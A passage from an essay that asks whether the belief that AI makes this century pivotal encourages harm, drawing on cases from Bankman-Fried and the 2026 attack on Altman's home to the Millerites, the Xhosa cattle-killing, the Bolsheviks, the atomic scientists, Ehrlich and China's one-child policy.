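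Bankman-Fried had come unusually close to saying in public that only total value matters. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He defended playing it repeatedly, at least as a pure hypothetical. The expected number of Earths grows by 2% each round, reaching about 1.22 after ten rounds, but the chance that anything is left by then is only about 0.1%. Someone willing to accept that bet may also be willing to gamble with other people's savings.

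The link to AI is weaker. As a student, when his main concern was animal welfare, Bankman-Fried had already decided to earn money in order to give it away. People with no philosophy at all also commit financial fraud. His case is better evidence of the danger of unrestrained maximising than of the danger of believing that AI makes this century pivotal.

The Future Fund's team resigned within days, including MacAskill, who had advised it. Karnofsky had published his warning about maximising only two months earlier, and said afterwards that he would make its reassuring passages less reassuring. He had been somewhat concerned about Bankman-Fried but had largely thought this wasn't his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with FTX. He concluded that the movement should work harder to identify people likely to do harm and warn others about them.

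### The Zizians

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) links six deaths to the Zizians, a cult-like group around Ziz LaSota. LaSota came from the Rationalists, an online community interested in philosophy and technology where many people worry about AI. According to Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence as a way to stop it.

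The deaths don't fit that aim very well. The dead were a landlord, the parents of one of the group's associates, a border patrol agent and two people from the group's own circle. None of them was building AI. The group also held militant views about animals and unusual theories about the mind. Fear of AI helped bring some of these people together, but it does little to explain whom they are accused of killing.

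The group had broken with organisations concerned about AI long before most of the deaths. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which had close ties to Yudkowsky's institute. Other Rationalists later published warnings about the group. Abrams notes that LaSota doesn't represent the community as a whole.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

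The clearest link between fear of AI and violence is the attack on Altman's San Francisco home on April 10, 2026. Nobody was hurt. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, and that a US attorney said the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Abrams writes that the accused man had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and that he had a document naming AI leaders to kill. If he wrote that document, his motive was almost exactly what critics of the belief had warned about.

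*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a woman who might have helped him. Details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If he was ill, he could still have been sincere, but it would be harder to say how much the belief contributed to the attack.

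The attack brought scrutiny of groups that campaign against AI development. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. It condemned the attack and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". The head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

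Neither group said only that violence would backfire. This matters because a reader who hears only that argument may think of a case where violence would work.

### What the rarity of violence shows

Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. Expecting a catastrophe is therefore a very poor way to predict whether a particular person will turn violent.

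The belief could still make violence more common. Suppose one person in ten million would commit an attack like this anyway, and fear of AI makes it ten times as likely. Among 20 million frightened people, there would be 20 attackers instead of two, although each person's chance of attacking would be only one in a million. There are too few real cases to tell whether the true multiplier is ten or one. Some people who attack over AI might have attacked for another cause if they had never heard of AI.

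The survey by Billet and colleagues gives some reason to suspect an effect, because people who thought the end was near were more willing to support measures such as martial law. But supporting a government measure is very different from committing a crime.

The rarity of extreme acts is even less reassuring about people with power. Most believers have never had the chance to act decisively, so we can infer little from their restraint about what the leaders of an AI company would do if they had a commanding lead and thought a reckless rival was six months behind. Critch found it reassuring in 2022 that the leading companies didn't seem to favour pivotal acts. Outsiders would have more reason for confidence if the companies had publicly committed to leaving such decisions to governments.

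Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks but avoid apocalyptic language. This is good advice for anyone who exaggerates, but it is harder to follow for someone who thinks extinction is likely, because an accurate statement of that view will sound apocalyptic however calmly they put it. They can at least explain what lawful action people can take, and say that violence would be wrong even if their forecast is right.

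### Does it crowd out present problems?

A milder charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. Müller and Spielkamp argue that this focus on imagined catastrophes suits AI companies, because it is less of a burden to them than being held to account for what their products do now. They also suggest that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations, which could weaken democracies and leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats.

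The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

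This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read only a few headlines. It also doesn't test effects on money or legislators' time, which are more limited than worry. A foundation that gives $1 million to alignment research can't give the same money to people fighting biased algorithms, and 80,000 Hours openly gave up most of its new work on other causes to concentrate on AI.

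Such choices take money and effort away from present problems only if those resources would otherwise have gone there. Many donors came to AI because they feared extinction, and might never have funded work on algorithmic bias. Legislators' time is easier to share, because some rules serve both purposes. An outside audit can look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and a whistleblower law protects employees who report either.

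## What happened to religious and revolutionary movements that thought their age decisive?

Singer bases his warning to proponents on the example of Marxism, which had some of the worst results of any such belief. Many other movements have thought they were living at the turning point of history, but most are hard to study. A congregation that waited a few months and then drifted apart may have left only a few pamphlets, while a famine or a terror leaves extensive records.

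Known cases almost certainly overstate how often these movements ended in disaster, because historians are less likely to find the ones that quietly dissolved. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 movements expected a decisive event, and that 10 ended in disaster, 40 became lasting institutions and 950 quietly dissolved. If historians can find all the disasters, half the lasting institutions and one in a hundred of the rest, they will know of about 40 movements. About a quarter of those will be disasters, compared with 1% of all 1,000.

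The Millerites, the Xhosa cattle-killing and the Bolsheviks are useful to compare because they are well documented and the people involved risked different things: property, food and political freedom. They show how believing one's age is decisive can do harm, but three famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from the Bible. The Book of Daniel says a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller counted each day as a year, starting from 457 BC, and arrived at 1843. His followers later noticed there was no year zero, which moved the date to 1844. When the spring of 1844 passed without Christ's return, a preacher named Samuel Snow proposed October 22, and Miller accepted the date about two weeks beforehand.

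Tens of thousands of people believed Miller. Some farmers left their crops in the fields, and some shopkeepers closed their shops or gave away their stock. Others paid off their debts or gave money to print warnings. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) quotes the historian Richard Kyle, who calls the Millerites "quite sober and unmarked by fanaticism", although they were reportedly willing to make very costly financial decisions as the dates approached.

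Most of this could be undone. A family that lost one harvest could plant again in the spring, though someone who had given away a farm couldn't demand it back. Many believers left the movement after October 22. One group concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. It grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which had 16.3 million members by 2012. Adventists still expect Christ to return soon, but they refuse to set a date. Another branch set new dates of 1874, 1878 and 1881, and its leaders went on to form the Jehovah's Witnesses.

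### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse was guarding fields against birds in Xhosaland, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape. She said two strangers, who gave the names of men long dead, had told her that the dead would rise if the people killed all their cattle. The strangers, she said, had called the animals unclean because people who practised witchcraft had reared them. The Xhosa were to plant no crops, dig new grain pits and build large new cattle-folds for healthy herds.

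The Xhosa had good reason to want such a promise. Britain had annexed about half their territory in 1847, and its troops had burned their crops and captured their cattle in the war of 1850–53. Then lungsickness, a disease that arrived on a ship carrying Dutch bulls, killed about 100,000 of their remaining cattle. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 (Peires, 1987, *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*). People couldn't eat the meat of sick animals or legally sell the hides of those the disease had killed, so an owner who expected to lose his herd anyway gave up little by slaughtering it early. Destroying grain and leaving fields unplanted was a much greater sacrifice.

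Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, describes how the movement survived repeated failures. Nongqawuse first expected the dead to rise in mid-August 1856. Hopes rose and failed again in November, January, February and May. Because the promise depended on everyone killing every animal, she and her uncle Mhlakaza could blame each failure on the minority who refused rather than on the prophecy. Believers then tried to kill the unbelievers' cattle and destroy their gardens, and the country came close to civil war.

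Peires estimates that about 85% of adult men obeyed, that they killed 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved to death. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The colonial historian George McCall Theal gave 25,000 as the lowest estimate of the deaths and about 50,000 as the usual one, while Bradford and Qotole (2008), in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, say only that tens of thousands died. The survivors couldn't undo what they had done, because a herd takes years to rebuild and the colonial government gave almost all their remaining land to white settlers and its African allies.

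Historians disagree about the causes. The governor, Sir George Grey, claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing to start a war. Many Xhosa came to believe that Grey had tricked their ancestors. Peires considers both stories fanciful. He thinks the movement couldn't have happened without lungsickness, but that the disease doesn't fully explain it. The one chiefdom that entirely refused to take part was one that the disease never reached. But the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle to it, and almost all of them refused too.

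Bradford and Qotole think historians have given too much weight to lungsickness and too little to Nongqawuse herself. They translate an 1888 debate in which the Xhosa historian William Gqoba and two others hardly mention the disease. Gqoba stresses the movement's Christian ideas. Bradford and Qotole also blame the colonial authorities, who took most of Xhosaland on the false grounds that the believers wanted war. Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited*, argues that the prophecies spread both because they drew on familiar religious stories and because times were hard.

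Peires has the better evidence about who took part. One chief, Feni, refused for almost a year and began killing his cattle only when they fell ill in April 1857, after most of the prophesied dates had passed unfulfilled. The participants in the 1888 debate were writing three decades later, so their silence about the disease is weaker evidence. However, Gqoba drew on what Xhosa elders told him, whereas most surviving sources, according to South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement*, come from colonial archives. Bradford and Qotole are also right that the government shares responsibility for what happened to starving people after it took their land, so the prophecy alone can't account for the death toll.

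### The Bolsheviks

Karl Marx taught that history passes through stages and that socialism would replace capitalism. Vladimir Lenin, who led Russia's Bolshevik party, argued during the First World War that capitalism had reached its final stage. He expected a revolution in Russia to set off others in Germany and across Europe. In September 1917 he told the Bolsheviks that "history will not forgive us" if they didn't take power immediately, and they took it within two months.

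Lenin and his colleagues used this view of history to justify coercion. In January 1918 they shut down Russia's elected Constituent Assembly, after winning only about a quarter of the vote. Lenin had argued that the interests of the revolution ranked above the assembly's formal rights. The party's secret police began mass executions that autumn, and armed squads seized grain from peasants. In *Terrorism and Communism* (1920), Leon Trotsky, who commanded the Red Army, defended the terror by arguing that anyone who wants the end must accept the means.

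The revolutions that Lenin expected in the rest of Europe failed or never came, but the Bolsheviks kept power. Lenin reversed some of their policies in 1921, when he faced peasant revolts and the start of a famine that killed about five million people. He replaced grain seizures with a tax and allowed private trade. But the party had already suppressed its rivals, and that same year it banned organised factions among its own members. This left few people able to stop Joseph Stalin when he began forcing peasants onto collective farms. Another famine killed at least five million people in 1932–33, and the secret police shot about 680,000 in 1937–38.

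The belief was not the only cause of the terror. The First World War had killed around two million Russian soldiers and destroyed the old state. The Bolsheviks then fought a civil war against opponents who also carried out massacres and had foreign support. Historians still dispute how much each factor mattered. Richard Pipes traced the terror largely to Lenin's ideas and methods, while Arno Mayer put more weight on the struggle between the revolution and its enemies.

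Other Marxists of the time suggest that the belief alone didn't lead to the violence. The Mensheviks, a rival Russian party, shared Marx's account of history but thought Russia wasn't ready for socialism, and they defended the elected assembly. Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary in Germany, agreed with Lenin that the moment was decisive, but in 1918 she criticised him for suppressing elections and the free press. So people could think they were living at history's turning point without concluding that one party should rule alone. To reach that conclusion, the Bolsheviks also had to believe that they understood history better than everyone else and needed nobody's permission to act on it.

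### Did the believers mean it?

Outsiders often doubt that people who predict the end of the world fully believe it. Augenblick and colleagues tested this using a prediction by Harold Camping, an American radio preacher. Camping said God would take the saved to heaven on May 21, 2011, and leave everyone else to five months of horror before destroying the world. His network spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. If Camping was right, money would be worthless after that date.

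In the two weeks before that date, the researchers offered his followers $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. Each person privately marked the amounts they would rather wait for. Their choices then had a 50% chance of counting for some people and a 6% chance for others. If the choices counted, the researchers drew a ball with an amount written on it. They paid that amount four weeks later if the person had marked it and $5 at once if not, so nobody could gain by misstating their preference.

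The researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who have similar beliefs but had no particular date in mind. After excluding four people, they analysed the choices of 23 Camping followers and 29 Adventists. The typical Adventist would wait for $7. Only one of Camping's followers would wait for less than $500, and that person wanted $200.

Someone who values $7 in a month the same as $5 today would value $500 in a month at about $357 today. If that person still chooses $5 today over the $500, they must think there is at most a 1.4% chance that the later money will be of any use. The followers were therefore at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy, assuming they were otherwise about as patient as the Adventists. The followers made the same choices whether or not the decision was likely to count.

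This is good evidence that the followers were sincere, but the sample was small and $500 is much less than a house or a career. About half the people approached declined after reading the consent form, some because it seemed like gambling. The followers might also have trusted the researchers less than the Adventists did.

Most people who believe this century is pivotal are far less certain. Someone who sees a 50% chance that money will soon be worthless, and who doesn't mind waiting or taking risks, should prefer anything over $10 later to $5 today. At 80%, the threshold rises to $25. People with odds like these still have strong reasons to prepare for being wrong, while someone who is 99% sure has very little reason to.

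### What happens after the date passes?

The best-known answer comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a flood on December 21, 1954, and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, committed members believed more firmly and started recruiting. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people try to relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

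Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that the 1956 book's main claims are false and that the researchers knew it. He draws on recently unsealed papers of Festinger's, which show that Martin's group was recruiting before the flood was due. Its members sent letters to magazines, planned a book and tried hard to convert visiting teenagers. The 1956 book also classifies similar events differently. Martin spent over an hour teaching a cemetery plot salesman in early December, which the book includes in a period of little recruiting, but it presents a similar session with an air force sergeant on December 18 as an example of energetic recruiting.

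The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to cancel the flood. Within months she told a magazine that she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up. The group broke up, and the 24 books of her later teachings contain no defense of the prediction.

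The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone finds Kelly's case decisive. Martin and her two closest followers kept believing in messages from aliens and gave up only the specific prophecy. Many later experiments that don't depend on this group also support cognitive dissonance. But Kelly's account fits what other researchers have found. One group of Pentecostals didn't start recruiting after their prophecy failed, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies hurt recruitment.

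Kelly adds that researchers have overestimated how often such groups survive, because a group that still exists is easier to find. One influential review listed five survivors, but he found that two had collapsed immediately, one had lost many members and the fate of another could not be verified. This selection bias can mislead in the opposite direction from popular history, which focuses on the disasters.

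The same problem affects the evidence about Camping's followers. Augenblick and colleagues couldn't easily contact them after May 21, so they read 1,538 posts on an online forum from the month before and the month after. Anyone who stopped believing had little reason to keep posting there. Two hours after the predicted time, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that the right time was midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed, someone pointed out that the clocks had changed for summer. The revisions continued until May 23, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

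A failed prediction doesn't reliably make believers more fervent. Many leave, and some of those who remain move the date or reinterpret the event. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, observers shouldn't assume that everyone who expected it will become a fanatic. To learn how many people lost confidence, they could record now who expects what and ask the same people again later, rather than rely on the movement's remaining members.

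### Dates, sacrifices and single plans

How strongly people hold a belief is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Camping's followers were almost certain of his prediction, but most of them survived its failure. The Xhosa suffered far more because they gave up the food they needed to live.

Setting one date after another can make a sacrifice grow, because people give up something before each date. Someone who kills half their remaining cattle before each of five dates ends up with about 3% of the herd, even if they never meant to risk everything. They would do better to decide at the start how much they can bear to lose in total.

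A single plan is most dangerous when it treats caution as betrayal. Nongqawuse's followers couldn't accept a neighbour who kept a few cows in case her prophecy failed, although those cows could have fed people when it did. The Bolsheviks silenced the people most likely to notice their mistakes. Proponents should be suspicious of any AI plan that works only if everyone commits to it fully.

Much of the advice that proponents give, such as Karnofsky's call for vigilance, passes this test. Racing a rival to build superintelligence does much worse, because nobody can undo the result if the builders were wrong about alignment. But avoiding irreversible sacrifices is risky too, since people who refuse to leave a valley until they are certain that the dam will break may drown. A believer therefore sometimes has to accept a permanent loss, and better evidence for the danger justifies a larger one.

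### Does revelation tell us anything about forecasting?

Proponents can object that Miller and Nongqawuse relied on revelation, while AI forecasters rely on evidence such as how quickly models improve. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that AI won't transform the world because Miller wrongly predicted Christ's return in 1844, since one prediction has no bearing on the other. A long record of failed predictions of human extinction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

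The objection is less convincing as a reason to ignore these movements altogether. Miller thought he was doing careful arithmetic, and the Bolsheviks called their theory scientific, so feeling that one has evidence is not enough. It matters more whether forecasters can say what would change their minds, and whether they do change them when it happens. MacAskill changed his mind when he began to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within a few years, though it is easier to revise a forecast towards urgency than to admit that a life's work was premature.

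People can move a predicted date in good faith. Augenblick and colleagues compare Camping's followers to scientists, who may reasonably keep a central theory after a prediction fails and correct a secondary assumption instead. A forecaster who moves the expected arrival of transformative AI from 2027 to 2032 because progress slowed may be reasoning well. But people who sold their homes or broke the law because they expected it in 2027 would still face the consequences, however good their evidence was.

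## What became of people who thought a new technology or trend had made their time decisive?

Proponents have more in common with people who argued from measurements and calculations than with followers of a prophecy. In the twentieth century, physicists warned of atomic bombs before anyone had built one, and biologists who studied population growth predicted mass famine. Later, a few engineers prepared for molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything. Only the physicists' forecast came true on time, and the physicists still disagreed about what to do.

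### Building the bomb before Germany could

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, he asked other physicists to keep their results secret. A team in Paris refused, and in the spring of 1939 it published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. That August, Szilard helped write a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. They warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled.

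The letter's effect is disputed. The government's first grant was only $6,000, and the American project became serious only after a British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The United States would probably have built one without the letter, but a six-month delay would have put the first test in January 1946, when the war with Japan might already have been over.

Szilard's fear was reasonable but mistaken, because the German army had given up hope of a wartime bomb by 1942. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start the British project because he too feared Germany, wanted a bomb only as a deterrent. Miller (2005), in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, quotes Rotblat's 1985 article, where he explained that he had never envisaged using the bomb, even against Germany. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he had doubts early on but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. He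 resigned in late 1944, when he learned that they had abandoned their project long before. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

According to Rotblat's article, some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Szilard and 69 others then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused publicly stated surrender terms, but Truman probably never saw the petition. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Historians still dispute whether the bombs saved more lives than they took by shortening the war.

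The physicists had a good reason to start but never agreed on what would make them stop. By the time that reason disappeared, the project employed more than 100,000 people and the army was running it. People who join an AI company because they fear a reckless rival could make the same mistake if the rival falls behind.

### Sharing the secret

Some scientists were already worried about what would happen after the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the US government's senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after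 the first American one, but the test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

A few people shared atomic secrets without permission. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, passed information to the Soviet Union and later said he had feared an American monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a committed communist, passed on much more. Historians generally think spying saved the Soviets a year or two in building their bomb. Whether this made the world safer is disputed. An earlier Soviet bomb may have discouraged an American attack, but it also meant Stalin had nuclear weapons before the Korean War.

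In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed placing atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe compare several proposals, including these three.

| Proposal | Who controls the materials | When America gives up its bombs | What happens to cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report, March | A UN authority owns all uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants | In phases, once the authority exists | Other countries get early warning, and have plants of their own |
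| Baruch Plan, June | The authority owns only the dangerous plants, while private companies can mine and refine | Late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Swift punishment that no country can veto |
| Gromyko Plan, June | Each country keeps its own | Within three months of the treaty taking effect | Each country punishes its own citizens, and the veto remains |

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the experts behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought inspections alone wouldn't work, so they wanted a UN authority to run the dangerous nuclear plants itself and spread them among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the agreement collapsed. But the plan also relied on "denaturing" uranium so that nobody could use it in weapons, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out is not technically possible.

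Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned the report into official American policy. He told the UN that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His changes made the plan harder for the Soviets to accept, because they would have had to reveal their resources first, while the United States could still lose little by withdrawing. The Soviet counterproposal was hard for the United States to accept, because it required the Americans to destroy their arsenal almost immediately.

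In such negotiations, the less a country risks in the first step, the less sure it needs to be that the other will cooperate. Suppose a completed deal is worth 10 units to each side. A country that has to risk 20 units before it knows whether the other will cooperate should go ahead only if it is more than two-thirds sure. If the first step risks only 2 units, it needs to be only about 17% sure.

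Better steps probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that mistrust and conflicting interests gave it several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda while continuing their bomb programmes. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

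America lost little by attempting control, because it gave nothing up, and some of the plan's ideas survived in weaker forms. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, introduced partial measures to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of inspections and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, though American promises to defend allies also helped.

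### Calls for preventive war

Other people wanted to use the American monopoly on the atomic bomb before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, favoured attacking first.

The reasoning of those who favored preventive war is easy to reconstruct. Suppose an early war would kill 20 million people, while a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 400 million. If the early war would certainly prevent the later one, fighting it saves lives on average as long as the later war is otherwise more than 5% likely. In 1948, many sensible people thought the chance was much higher.

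The weak point is the word "certainly", because the United States had too few bombs to be sure of a quick victory. Even if it had won, it would have had to stop the Soviet Union, and every other country, from building a bomb later. The feared war hasn't happened in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, but the Cuban missile crisis came so close that this is only weak evidence the risk was low. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the air force suspended a general who had advocated it. The calls for preventive war may have given Soviet leaders another reason to hurry, but the harm would have been far greater if Truman had acted on them.

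### What Pugwash achieved

Russell later changed his approach. In 1955 he and Einstein issued a manifesto against nuclear war, and two years later 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Rotblat helped organise the meetings that followed. Participants came as individuals, so they could discuss ideas their governments weren't ready to propose.

Their influence is clearest in missile defence. If a country can shoot down half of all incoming missiles, a rival that wants 100 to get through has to build 200. American scientists explained this to their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, when Soviet leaders still saw defences as harmless. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists much of the credit, but both governments also wanted to save money. Pugwash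 participants also discussed how to detect underground explosions, a problem that was one of the main obstacles to a ban on nuclear tests.

In 1995 Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Of everything the atomic scientists did, the conferences are the most likely to have helped, though nobody can say how much. They needed no secrecy or force, and the participants could have stopped at any time.

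### The famine that didn't come

The biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife Anne, in 1968. On the first page he declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve. The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. Agronomists such as Norman Borlaug had already developed more productive wheat and rice. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) reports that food supplies have grown faster than population on every continent over the past 60 years. India, which Ehrlich had thought beyond saving, became a food exporter.

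Ehrlich told the broadcaster VOA in 2006 that measures taken after he and others raised the alarm had reduced the number of large famines. He also said that hunger had become a "dispersed famine", in which 10 to 15 million people a year died because they lacked an adequate diet. The second point is serious, but those deaths had much more to do with poverty than with a global shortage of food.

His first point is weak because new crops were spreading before his book came out, and lower birth rates reduce population growth slowly. About 120 million babies were born each year at the time. If his warnings had immediately cut births by a tenth, the world would have had 120 million fewer people after ten years, or less than 3% of its population. A reduction that small couldn't have prevented mass starvation.

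Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) credits the book with helping to make contraception more widely available, which improved women's health. But Dorling says that the Ehrlichs' work also encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret.

### Sterilisation in India

Ehrlich had openly supported compulsion. Demsas (2026) recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to sterilise men who had had enough children, and should have sent helicopters and surgical instruments. Ehrlich called this "coercion in a good cause".

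In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. In 1976 her health minister, Karan Singh, issued a statement that allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. Two years earlier he had been known for saying that development was the best contraceptive. *Getting family planning and population back on track* quotes the 1976 statement, in which he argued that India couldn't wait for education and economic development to lower birth rates because "the time factor is pressing".

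Doctors in India carried out 8.3 million sterilisations between April 1976 and February 1977, 6.2 million of them vasectomies, according to *Male sterilization and violence*. The year before, they had sterilised about 1.5 million men. The total was nearly double the government's target of 4.3 million. An official commission later received 1,778 complaints of deaths. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports that the campaign fell most heavily on poor people and lower castes. The campaign also damaged voluntary family planning and helped Indira Gandhi lose the 1977 election.

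Ehrlich's book was at most a small part of the cause. India had run a family planning programme since the early 1950s, and the prime minister's son Sanjay made sterilisation his personal project. Madhyamam's *Muslim village remembers horror of Emergency-era forced sterilisation* reports that the World Bank provided $66 million and the United States linked food aid to sterilisation targets. During the Emergency, officials who missed their quotas could lose their pay or jobs, and villages that resisted could lose their irrigation. The sense of crisis gave officials an excuse, but the suspension of civil liberties made them much harder to stop.

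### A model of China in 2080

The link between a forecast and a policy is clearer in China. Song Jian, a missile scientist, used computers to project the country's population a century ahead. According to the Taipei Times (2026), he and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that the population was on track to reach 4.26 billion by 2080, and the leadership then decided to go ahead with the one-child policy.

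Small changes in such a model's assumptions have large effects. China had nearly a billion people, and growth of about 1.5% a year for a century produces roughly the number that Song and Tian feared, while growth of 0.5% produces only about 1.6 billion. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) show in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* that fertility was already falling quickly before the policy began, from almost six births per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade. Coercion caused much of that fall even before the policy. Under Mao, officials were already limiting families to two or three children, monitoring women's menstrual cycles and pressing them to have abortions.

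Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that Song arbitrarily adapted work by the Club of Rome, an international group known for its computer models of global collapse, and convinced China's leaders that a one-child limit was the only way out. Whyte and colleagues put more weight on the leaders' wish to raise income per person, and note that they were already considering such a limit in 1978, before Song's projections. Both accounts can be right if the leaders wanted a stricter policy and the model made an extreme version seem scientifically necessary.

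In 1983, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet fertility only fluctuated for most of the 1980s. Whyte and colleagues think a two-child policy could have lowered it with far less suffering. They also reject the official claim that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. It depends on the assumption that birth rates would hardly have fallen without birth limits, but rates fell by more than a third by 1998 in 16 countries that had similar rates in 1970 and no compulsory programmes.

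### Preparing for molecular machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny "assemblers" that would position atoms precisely enough to build almost any stable structure. They might cure diseases and make goods almost free, but they might also produce weapons cheaply or copy themselves until they had consumed the Earth's resources, a scenario known as "grey goo". Drexler and his supporters founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology, and in 1999 they drafted safety guidelines for people who might develop it.

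Nobody has built an assembler. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found no scientific consensus on whether a later version of the idea is feasible. In a 2006 review, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but said the calculations couldn't reliably predict what such systems would do. In 2015 Drexler and a colleague thought advanced versions might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The decade has passed, but with so little investment that their forecast hasn't really been tested.

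Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggests that the nanotechnology community around Drexler may have hurt its own prospects. Its members sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the publicity and kept them out. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme, it funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science and largely excluded Drexler. Muehlhauser stresses that these are rough impressions, and that doubts about feasibility alone might explain the field's slow growth.

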